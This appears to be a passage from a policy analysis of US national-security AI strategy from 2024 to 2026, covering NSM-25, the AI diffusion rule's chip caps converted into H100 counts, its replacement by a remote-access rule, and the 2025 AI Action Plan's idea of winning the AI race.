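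Sullivan defended talking to China about AI. Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue on AI risk and safety, and American experts met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan called the meeting "a candid and constructive initial conversation". He said such talks were meant to improve understanding of the risks and "counter misperceptions", but did not reduce American concern about China's use of AI for repression and disinformation. He presented them as an exchange of information in which the American lead was not open to negotiation.

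The companion framework to NSM-25 forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. CSIS thought that American officials had probably raised this subject in the Geneva talks with China, and that China might see the ban as complementing American diplomacy. On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

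The 2021 commission had recommended seeking such a statement from China. Agreement was probably easy because neither government had to give up a capability it wanted, and neither asked the other for proof. The statement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. The Lima statement shows that the two governments could agree on a particular use of AI. It is weak evidence of whether they could agree on chips or on the power of models, where a limit would set the leader back more than the follower.

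Sullivan pointed to a nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution on AI that had passed unanimously with China as a co-sponsor, and Biden told the State Department to build on it. More than fifty countries had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which deals more directly with weapons, but China had not.

| Question | NSM-25 | Sullivan's speech, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
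| What counts as success? | Absent: preeminence and leadership on norms, with no level set for either | Absent: a competition to win, with no test for winning |
| What is the lead for? | Stated: security, growth and avoiding surprise; with partners, less misuse, fewer accidents and a check on digital authoritarianism | Stated, broadly: AI that serves the United States, its partners and its values |
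| What place do others get? | Stated: allies develop AI and write rules with Washington; unnamed competitors must not catch up, and the State Department decides how to engage them | Stated: China is a competitor to outpace and to talk to; other countries are partners and users of American technology |
| When would the lead end? | Absent | Absent |

The first grade for NSM-25 is harsh. Biden named two things to measure, which is more than Sullivan did in either speech, and a reader could defend a grade of "stated" by quoting section 2(c). But an outsider applying the measures would not know what result to look for.

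### How analysts read it

Most early readers thought the memorandum was about competition. Allen and Goldston thought that most of it explained how the United States intended to outcompete China. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, thought the administration took seriously the threat of losing "the global AI race". The text supports their view that competition motivated the memorandum. Biden warned that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than American companies could match without government help. But he did not use the word "race", and more than half of the pages deal with testing models and the government's own use of AI. Sullivan would have answered that the country competes by adopting AI quickly and carefully.

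Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*, stressed the safeguards and presented the memorandum as an attempt to reconcile security with privacy and human rights. Biden did refer to those rights repeatedly. But under the companion framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and had to report each waiver to superiors within three days. The safeguards also concern how the American government should behave while it leads, not how long it means to lead.

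Allen and Goldston suggested that NSM-25 gave allies a fuller reason for the October 2022 chip controls. The written case for the controls had rested on Chinese military uses, especially for weapons of mass destruction, and some allies had found that too weak a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. The reason in NSM-25 was the strategic importance of frontier AI as a whole. This explains the controls better, but it also makes them harder to end. Allies could imagine a settlement on particular military uses, but a reason based on the technology's general importance will last as long as the technology is important.

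Allen and Goldston also thought that a second Trump administration might cancel some provisions and keep others, since Trump too wanted much more electricity for AI. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that he eventually rescinded the whole memorandum and its associated guidance.

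## The 2025 AI diffusion rule

Biden's memorandum of October 2024 gave no figure for the American lead. A week before he left office, his Commerce Department issued a regulation that contained many figures, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544). It took effect from 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

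Earlier controls on advanced chips, beginning in October 2022, applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. In the 2025 rule, BIS extended them to the whole world, including allies, and set out how much AI computing power each country could buy from American suppliers and on what terms.

### How the rule worked

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the product of speed and bits per operation, as it did in October 2022. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (computing power relative to chip area) of at least 5.92. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to any country, but BIS waived or eased the requirement for some buyers, depending on where the chips would go and where the buyer had its headquarters. It sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call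 tiers.

- The close allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.
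- The barred countries were China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, plus Macau. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them all. BIS kept its existing strict rules for them and would normally refuse a licence, even if a company based in one of them wanted the chips for a data centre somewhere else.
- The middle group was everyone else, about 120 countries by the count in Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. It included Poland, Israel, India and Brazil.

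Buyers in the middle group had three ways to get chips.

1. A company could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, as long as the exporter told BIS.
2. For larger orders the exporter could apply for a licence. BIS would normally approve these applications until the country as a whole reached a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse them. If the country's government gave Washington assurances that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent.
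3. A company could apply to become an authorised data-centre operator (in the rule's term, a "national validated end user"). It then had its own cap in each country where BIS had authorised it. That cap rose from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027.

Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a wider authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the barred countries. BIS allowed holders to place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

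In return, authorised operators had to meet many conditions, including securing their data centres to a high federal standard, reporting their chips to BIS twice a year and having no ties to the armed forces of a barred country. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries.

The last part of the rule required a licence from BIS to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient was based outside the United States and its close allies. Companies from the close allies could store the weights in any country that was not barred, provided the building met security rules. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export law, so a developer in the middle group would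 have needed permission to export its own model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted open models from its controls on model weights, along with any closed model less capable than the best open one. It reasoned that there was little reason to steal a closed model when a better one was freely available.

### The cap in Nvidia chips

The TPP figures mean little until they are converted into chips. Nvidia's H100 was a common choice for training large models in 2023 and 2024. It performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The cap on a middle-group country was therefore:

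790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A government that gave the fullest assurances could double the cap:

1,580,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 100,000 chips

The results are so round that BIS officials probably started from a number of H100s and multiplied. The other limits also come out close to whole thousands or hundreds. Finance News Network's figure of 1,700 H100s for the licence-free allowance matches the arithmetic.

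| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, with the fullest assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One authorised operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
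| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The country cap covered the total installed over three years, so a country that bought 50,000 H100s in 2025 could get no more under it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, nor did chips that had broken or left the country. A country buying newer, faster chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them.

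Authorised operators had separate caps, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that their chips did not count against the country cap. A country with three nationally authorised operators could therefore have had 960,000 H100s in 2027, on top of the 50,000 or 100,000 for everyone else. BIS wanted this difference because it hoped tight country caps would encourage companies to accept its security conditions.

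The rule is inconsistent about whether this route also required an agreement with Washington. BIS wrote in one paragraph that it might seek assurances from a government before authorising an operator there, but in another it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of authorisation. On the stricter reading, a country without an agreement was limited to 50,000 chips, plus small orders and whatever allied companies chose to build there.

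The rule would have let allied companies build a lot. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 250,000 of them in the middle group and the barred countries' neighbours, with up to 70,000 in any one country. It could have installed more chips in Brazil than all of Brazil's unauthorised buyers together were allowed over three years. But the American company would have owned those chips and could have removed them.

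### The world the numbers describe

The rule's limits imply a fairly definite end-state, although BIS did not write a vision statement. Companies would train the most advanced models in the United States and 18 close allies. Authorised operators, including American ones, could not train a model above the weights threshold anywhere else without permission, nor rent chips to companies based elsewhere for that purpose. Most countries would have enough computing power to run models, adapt them and train weaker ones. China and the other barred countries would get none of the controlled chips or weights.

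BIS put no new limits on using American models over the internet, and operators could still rent out chips for running models. A Chinese company might therefore have lawfully used an American model, or rented chips in a third country to run its own. The rule focused on where chips and weights were physically located and who owned them.

BIS also set a time gap, writing that the caps for authorised operators allowed clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those needed to train the most advanced models. This gap applied to countries that were mostly friendly, whereas the 2021 commission's two generations referred to the gap with China in chip manufacturing. BIS gave no figure for the gap with China.

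To maintain the gap as the frontier advanced, BIS set the cap for operators in the middle group to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, about as fast as it expected frontier clusters to grow. If its forecast was right, these operators would always have been limited to clusters the size of those the leaders had built a year earlier.

The cap of 50,000 chips per country left enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold at which BIS considered weights dangerous. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at a third of top speed, which is plausible for a large training run, would reach that threshold in about ten weeks. BIS described the cap as letting these countries develop any model "short of the frontier", but as the frontier advanced, a model short of it could exceed the fixed threshold. The rule explicitly banned authorised operators from training above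 the threshold. BIS could have added a similar condition to ordinary licences, but it did not commit to doing so.

### When BIS thought frontier models became dangerous

The preamble, in which BIS explained its reasons, puts the danger point at 10^26 operations. Models below it had already shown "concerning capabilities", but BIS thought the next generation would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. It had several in mind:

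- non-experts making chemical or biological weapons
- powerful cyberattacks
- military and intelligence uses
- mass surveillance

BIS admitted that the amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures when they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because that was the lowest level it could still hope to control. Controls on smaller models would not have worked, because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models.

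The exemption for models weaker than the best open one makes this clearer. If a developer had published a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 operations, many closed models above 10^26 would no longer have been controlled, although they would have been just as dangerous as before. Any developer, including a Chinese company, could have loosened the American control this way. BIS did not control open models because it judged that "for now" their benefits outweighed the risks, and because it knew of none above 10^26.

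### What the year was for, and what came after 2027

BIS gave more reasons for its gap than the earlier strategies gave for their leads. It wanted to keep dangerous models away from hostile states and terrorists, and it wanted American leadership in AI, which it treated as a requirement of the 2018 export control law. It also wanted people abroad to benefit from AI, and wrote that this was impossible unless trustworthy foreign buyers could get chips in large quantities.

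The rule's most unusual rationale was safety. BIS expected "staged, responsible diffusion" to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. This is close to the end-state in which a lead provides time to make AI safe. However, foreign buyers would have had to wait while American companies could have kept training larger models at full speed. Nothing in the rule made the spread of a generation depend on whether the safeguards had worked, and the caps would have risen on schedule regardless.

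BIS set no caps for the years after 2027, citing the "evolving nature of national security requirements, the geopolitical landscape, and the AI industry", and promised to review the caps every year with the departments of State, Energy and Defense. The licence requirement had no end date, so on a literal reading, a country that had filled its cap by the end of 2027 would have faced refusals until BIS issued a new one. BIS probably meant to issue one well before then, but buyers planning a data centre for 2028 could not know what it would be.

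The preamble also does not address the possibility that China would catch up. BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing "increasingly powerful models", so it did not try to control models behind the frontier. By the same logic, controls on frontier weights would become pointless once a rival had equally good models, but BIS did not draw that conclusion. The open-model exemption would have lifted some of the controls automatically if China had matched American models and published the weights, but every control would have stayed in place if China had kept the weights secret.

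| Question | The diffusion rule, January 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| What counts as success? | Implied: frontier training in the United States and close allies, and authorised operators elsewhere about 12 months behind. Absent for the distance to China |
| What is the lead for? | Stated: keeping dangerous models from adversaries, leadership, benefits abroad, and time to develop safeguards |
| What place do others get? | Stated: 18 close allies nearly equal to the United States, about 120 countries with conditional access, and the rest barred |
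| When would the lead end? | Absent: caps to 2027, with no end to the licence requirement |

### The objections

Critics objected that the rule divided America's partners. It classed ten of the European Union's 27 members as close allies and put the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group, even though the EU is a single market. According to Finance News Network, Ken Glueck, an executive at the software company Oracle, complained that the rule put Israel and Yemen in the same group.

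BIS chose the close allies by two tests. Their governments had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or smuggling of chips to barred countries, and their companies had to be likely to use AI to further shared security interests. BIS did not publish its ratings of individual countries or describe how a country could join the close allies. A middle-group government that did everything Washington asked could get a higher cap and still remain in the middle group. The default cap was the same for India and Malta, although India has more than two thousand times as many people.

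Glueck's comparison is a little unfair, because the countries in the middle group would not have fared equally. Israeli companies would surely have had a better chance than Yemeni ones of becoming authorised operators. But the complaint was partly about status, which a higher cap would not have settled, because the Israeli and Polish governments had to ask for something that Norway and New Zealand received automatically.

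The other main objection was that the limits would push buyers to Chinese suppliers. Oracle and Nvidia both made this argument, and in April 2025 seven Republican senators warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that customers would turn to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. Both companies had an interest in selling more, though this does not make them wrong. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) adds that other AI companies publicly supported the rule.

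The strength of this objection depends on whether Chinese companies had chips to sell, and in early 2025 they probably could not have supplied many. The October 2022 controls had restricted their access to the machines for making advanced chips, and China's own AI developers wanted whatever its factories produced. A buyer who needed fewer than 1,700 H100s a year also had no reason to switch. The objection is stronger as a claim about the 2030s. A government planning its computing supply over ten years knew its cap for only the first three, which gave it a good reason to keep a second supplier in mind.

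### The authors' defence

BIS answered some of these objections in advance. Its central argument was that chips and model weights can be diverted. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in various uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and weights are harder to contain because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. If BIS controlled exports only to countries where it had already found smuggling, smugglers could move to another country. A worldwide license requirement would let officials see where the chips went.

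BIS also argued that the burden was small. Small orders and allied companies needed no licence, open models could spread freely, and foreign users could still reach the best American models over the internet. American companies needed to build abroad to serve their customers, and one authorisation would let them do so in many countries. BIS said the three-year schedule of caps would give the industry more predictability.

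The argument about leaks supports a worldwide licence or reporting requirement better than it supports the caps. If Polish companies kept good records and let inspectors in, their 60,000th chip would be no more likely to reach China than their 40,000th. The caps make more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters in a few countries, or to press governments and companies to accept American conditions. BIS acknowledged the second purpose. When discussing the first, it wrote about clusters in destinations with a low risk of "diversion or misuse", so it is unclear whether it also worried about friendly countries becoming competitors.

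BIS did not answer the objection about Chinese substitutes. It required authorised operators to stop depending on Chinese AI chips, so it was aware of the competition, but it did not estimate in the preamble how many buyers the caps would turn away or how soon Chinese factories could supply them.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

The compliance date fell nearly four months into Trump's presidency, so his officials could stop the rule before companies had to obey it. Early in May the Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule that unleashes American innovation and ensures American AI dominance". Finance News Network reported that officials were considering separate deals with individual governments instead of the three groups, which would make chips a bargaining tool in trade talks. The new rule might be stricter in one respect,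 since a source told the network that the licence-free allowance could fall from 1,700 H100s to 500.

On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule burdened industry, damaged relations with partners by giving them "second-tier" status, and would have "stifled American innovation" (Swanson, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register, with a replacement to follow (update to Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

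Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. The Biden administration had a similar aim, but the two administrations disagreed about which countries to trust and whether to set numerical limits on exports.

The new officials also acted against the Chinese alternative that critics of the rule had warned about. On the same day, BIS issued guidance that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world might break American export law, because the makers had probably used American technology without permission. Mondaq therefore saw no broad retreat from export controls on AI.

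### Eighteen months without a replacement

The formal notice did not come in 2025. The GAO's lawyers later found that the rule was still legally in effect, and the text of the regulations supports this finding. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on selling some chips to China by amending a paragraph that came from the diffusion rule. On 26 August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still contained the 25, 7 and 50 per cent limits on where authorised operators could put their chips.

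Commerce did try a replacement. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft that set conditions by the size of the data centre instead of the country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes three levels:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would get quick approval.
- Medium-sized operators would need permission before applying for a licence, and would have to admit American inspectors.
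- An organisation with 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would probably need its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. An official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. Its top level kept one element of Biden's diffusion rule, security assurances from foreign governments in exchange for access, and would also have required the foreign operator to spend money in America.

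### The replacement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which BIS said "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to Holland & Knight, the rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the control on weights, the licence-free allowances for small orders and close allies, and the scheme for authorising data-centre operators. Ending that scheme also removed the operators' caps and the limits on where American companies could place their chips.

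The new rule mainly restricts renting computing power. Sending covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the data centre provides companies based in China or another barred country with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s. At a third of their top speed, 750 H100s would take nearly 13 years to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS set the limit far below what a company would need to train a frontier model from scratch.

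According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres or by selling through an intermediary. The requirement can also apply to chips that arrived long ago if the operator later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Operators who already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

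BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies that the US government has approved in advance.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls the new rule a second diffusion rule in its title. The two rules are alike in that data centres everywhere must satisfy BIS. But the Biden rule limited how much computing power friendly countries could own, while the Trump rule limits how much Chinese companies can use. A Polish company can now buy any number of H100s, provided it checks who its customers are. The twelve-month gap is gone, along with the idea that a new generation of models should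 spread only after people have had time to study it.

The replacement may not last either. BIS said that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The firm also questions the rule's legal basis. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the operator ships nothing to the customer, and it had asked Congress to extend its powers to cover remote access. BIS issued the rule before Congress had done so, and is still taking comments.

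## The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration had not yet published its own AI strategy when it announced in May 2025 that it would drop Biden's diffusion rule. It published one on 23 July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with the words "Winning the Race" above the title. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They called the plan "our roadmap to victory", so it is a natural place to look for a description of what winning would mean.

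### Where the goal came from

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he made American dominance in AI national policy and told his advisers to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 AI order that might obstruct that policy.

Trump's order does not mention a race, China or allies. The plan introduced the idea of a race, and its signatories described the order as "calling for America to retain dominance in this global race". In the same paragraph, they wrote that the country was racing to "achieve" dominance.

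The plan's most ambitious wording is in a quotation from Trump, placed before the introduction, in which he calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan gives no source for the quotation. The earliest use appears to be Executive Order 14177, which Trump signed on the same day as Executive Order 14179 to set up a panel of science advisers for two years. In that order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), he was writing about AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology together, and he set no end date for the dominance. The plan replaces quantum computing and advanced biotechnology with an ellipsis.

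"Unchallenged" is a harder target than any earlier one if it means that nobody tries to compete, because success then depends on China giving up. The 2021 commission wanted the United States to be two chip generations ahead of China, which it could have achieved even with China trying as hard as it could. "Unchallenged" could also mean only that nobody competes successfully. In May 2025 David Trulio, interviewing Kratsios for the Milken Institute (2025), read him the phrase and asked how he worked towards it each day. Kratsios replied with a two-part strategy, to promote American technology and to protect it, which he had already presented in Texas (The Washington Times, 2025). This strategy is a method that a government could follow for any length of time.

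Some of the plan's other language first appeared in *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (Trump, 2025), dated 26 March. In it, Trump asked how the country could become the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies, recalled that the Apollo programme "won us the space race", and promised a "Golden Age of American Innovation". He modelled the letter on one that Franklin Roosevelt sent to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, near the end of the Second World War. Roosevelt asked how to use wartime science after the war, whereas Trump's first question was how to keep an advantage over rivals, and he didn't ask what should follow.

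### The three pillars

The plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), and groups them into three pillars.

- **Innovation.** Agencies would remove regulations that slow AI down and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. They would also encourage open models, help workers to retrain, fund research and use more AI themselves, including in the armed forces.
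- **Infrastructure.** The government would speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, expand the electricity supply and train more electricians and other technicians.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States would export its AI, tighten export controls, oppose Chinese influence in international bodies and test the most powerful models for dangers to national security.

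Most of the plan is about domestic policy. Most of the evidence about an end-state is in the two-page introduction and the international pillar, which takes up four of the plan's 23 pages.

### What would count as winning

The AI Action Plan states that the United States and its allies must win the AI race, just "like we won the space race." The 2021 commission had rejected the comparison with the race to the moon.

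The 2025 AI Action Plan uses the space race as an example of winning, but it describes no equivalent of the moon landing, no point at which the effort could ease, and no arrangement with the other side. The space race had all three. In 1961 John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. The United States did it in July 1969 and stopped going after 1972. Washington and Moscow joined a treaty in 1967 that barred them from claiming the moon or putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked.

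In *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of a conversation held a week after the plan's release, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies remarked that the space race had "easily definable metrics", such as putting a human in space. He asked how Kratsios would know whether America was building data centres fast enough. Kratsios said he would probably track the time from a permit application to the start of construction. That is a sensible measure for data centres, but a government could halve that time and still fall behind China, so it cannot show who is winning the AI race.

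The plan suggests a few other tests. America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", its technology must become the "gold standard", and whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards. The signatories thought the country was already ahead on several of these tests, writing that it led in data-centre construction, chip performance and models. At CSIS, Kratsios added the best cloud services and applications to the list.

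If American technology was already the best, the remaining task was to get other countries to use it. Kratsios said everyone in the world should use American technology. In a White House press release (2025), Rubio wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". The word "continues" implies that the United States had already won by this test too. Nobody stated what share of the world's users would be enough, and the export programme that followed had to address that question.

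"Winning" may just have been a livelier way of writing "staying ahead". In *AI've Got a Plan*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Kratsios (2025) described the plan as a strategy "to maintain global leadership in AI". He said it was urgent because the United States had held a comfortable lead in 2020, but by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly". On this reading, the plan is consistent and its goal is to stay ahead indefinitely.

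### What victory would bring, and to whom

The AI Action Plan says that winning the AI race would bring a "new golden age" of flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". According to the plan, AI would help Americans discover materials and drugs and read ancient scrolls that nobody can read today, and it would change how they learn. The plan compares the result to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once.

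The 2025 AI Action Plan promises that AI will raise the living standards of all Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It also recommends funding rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that the golden age the plan envisions might not include everyone at once.

The military purpose is narrower. According to the plan, the armed forces must adopt AI "aggressively" if the country is to keep its "global military preeminence". The plan recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, so that it could use AI fully in a major conflict. This is one of the few specific situations the plan describes in which the government would use the American advantage.

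The Action Plan mentions allies in its sentence about winning but not in the one about the golden age. Allies would get access to American products and be protected from depending on an adversary's technology. Biden's 2024 memorandum listed the fair distribution of AI's benefits among the aims of international agreements, and his officials wanted the diffusion rule to bring benefits abroad. The Action Plan has no comparable aim for the rest of the world.

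Still, the plan is a list of jobs for American agencies from a president who promised to put America first, and a drug discovered in Boston would also help patients elsewhere. Kratsios was more forthcoming at CSIS, where he said that many governments wanted AI for their people and needed help seeing what it could do in public services such as taxes and health records. But his main worry was that those governments might choose non-American models.

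### An alliance on American terms

The third pillar contains the plan's clearest statement of what to do with the lead. America should "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance", while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The signatories treated the lead as temporary and sought to use it to build an alliance that would outlast it. Of the five possible end-states, this comes closest to a world that relies on American products, with some elements of an American-led, rules-based order.

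The Action Plan would offer the full range of American chips, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Members' purchases would have to meet Washington-approved security requirements, and the State Department would write a plan to "induce key allies" to adopt matching export controls. The Action Plan does not mention a treaty, a vote for members or a promise that America would keep supplying them.

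The signatories also wrote down what would happen to allies that did not cooperate. If American companies may not sell something to an adversary and an ally's companies sell it instead, officials call this backfilling. Washington should ask allies not to do it. If they do, it should use two kinds of pressure:

- The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can forbid a sale between two other countries.
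- Secondary tariffs are import taxes on a country because of its trade with a third country.

Emily Kilcrease, commenting for CNAS, wanted more emphasis on rewards, such as faster licences for allies that tighten their own controls. She wrote that allies already knew about the threats, and that rules that reach into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to get around.

The plan treats "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security. It therefore says officials should explore ways to check where chips are located and have intelligence agencies help find smuggled ones. It also says the Commerce Department should control the component systems inside chip-making machines, because existing controls mostly covered whole machines. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS supported this proposal but warned that American firms would lose the revenue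 that pays for their research if foreign suppliers could still sell similar parts.

The administration's decisions were less firm. It had just allowed Nvidia to apply for licences to sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip. Kratsios said at CSIS that the government wanted to keep the highest-end chips out of China but was "not necessarily cutting everything off". He was most worried about Chinese companies training large models on chips in other countries, and thought that data-centre operators could easily spot these runs if they checked their customers. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS reported that after the H20 decision many allies were asking what the American strategy was. Washington was asking them to give up sales in China while it reopened some of its own.

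The plan's approach to international bodies is mostly defensive. It says that the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and others have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and reflect American values. Michael Depp of CNAS saw little new in this apart from the tone. He wrote that Washington had long doubted that the UN should make enforceable rules for AI, and had itself proposed several vague codes.

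Biden had said that success would partly depend on "effective global norms". Trump's officials also wanted to set the world's standards, but they expected to do it by having the largest AI industry. This approach doesn't require China's agreement, and it gives other governments less influence over the standards they would have to live with.

### China after the race

The plan's introduction names no opponent, though outside commentators such as Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote of "the race with China". The main text says that China built up its electricity grid while America's stagnated, and it calls on the government to test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and to counter Chinese influence.

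If the United States won on these terms, most other countries would use American AI, follow American export controls and prefer American standards. China would be outside that system, with its own chips and models and presumably some customers. The controls on China would continue, because the plan names no Chinese action that would lift them. In that position, the Chinese government would have good reason to keep competing. "Unchallenged" dominance would therefore require either holding China back indefinitely or offering it terms that it preferred to competing, and the plan contains no such terms.

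Kratsios's remarks leave room for China to be a customer. "Everyone in the world" literally includes Chinese buyers, and the H20 sales would supply them with chips a step behind the best. If this was the policy, it resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. It would also be easier for both sides to accept permanently than a complete ban, since each would get something from it. But the plan's signatories wrote of denying access, so a reader could not have inferred this policy from the plan.

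As a nominee in February 2025, Kratsios told senators that "the shape of the future global order" would depend on who led in AI and other technologies, according to The Standard's *Trump science policy nominee calls China most formidable technology science competitor*. He called China America's main geopolitical rival. In *Trump's Seizure of Tech Power*, Tang (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing a month before the plan came out, thought that the United States was using technology to reshape the global order and argued for cooperation with shared gains instead. Neither man described an order in which one country led and the other accepted its lead.

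### The lead as a warning

The plan recommended that officials test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said that because America was ahead, dangers in its models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This suggests that the signatories expected America's lead to be short.

The Action Plan therefore expected rivals to reach the current American level soon, even with the tighter export controls it recommended in the same pillar. This doesn't mean it expected China to catch up, because American companies would probably have better models by the time China matched the best American one of 2025. The sentence is compatible with a permanent but short American lead. It is harder to reconcile with dominance, because a country is clearly facing a challenge if its rivals keep acquiring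 its dangerous capabilities soon after it does.

The sentence also suggests a use for the lead. If American testers find that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the government has time to prepare before a foreign model can do the same. One such preparation in the plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that check their customers and what they order. This is a version of the end-state in which the lead provides time for safety, but here the government would use the time to prepare defences while American companies went on building more powerful models.

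The value of the warning depends on how much time it gives, which the plan does not estimate. The plan calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to compare American and adversary systems, and for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far each side's security services have adopted AI. It does not specify what results would be good enough.

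### What is missing from the text

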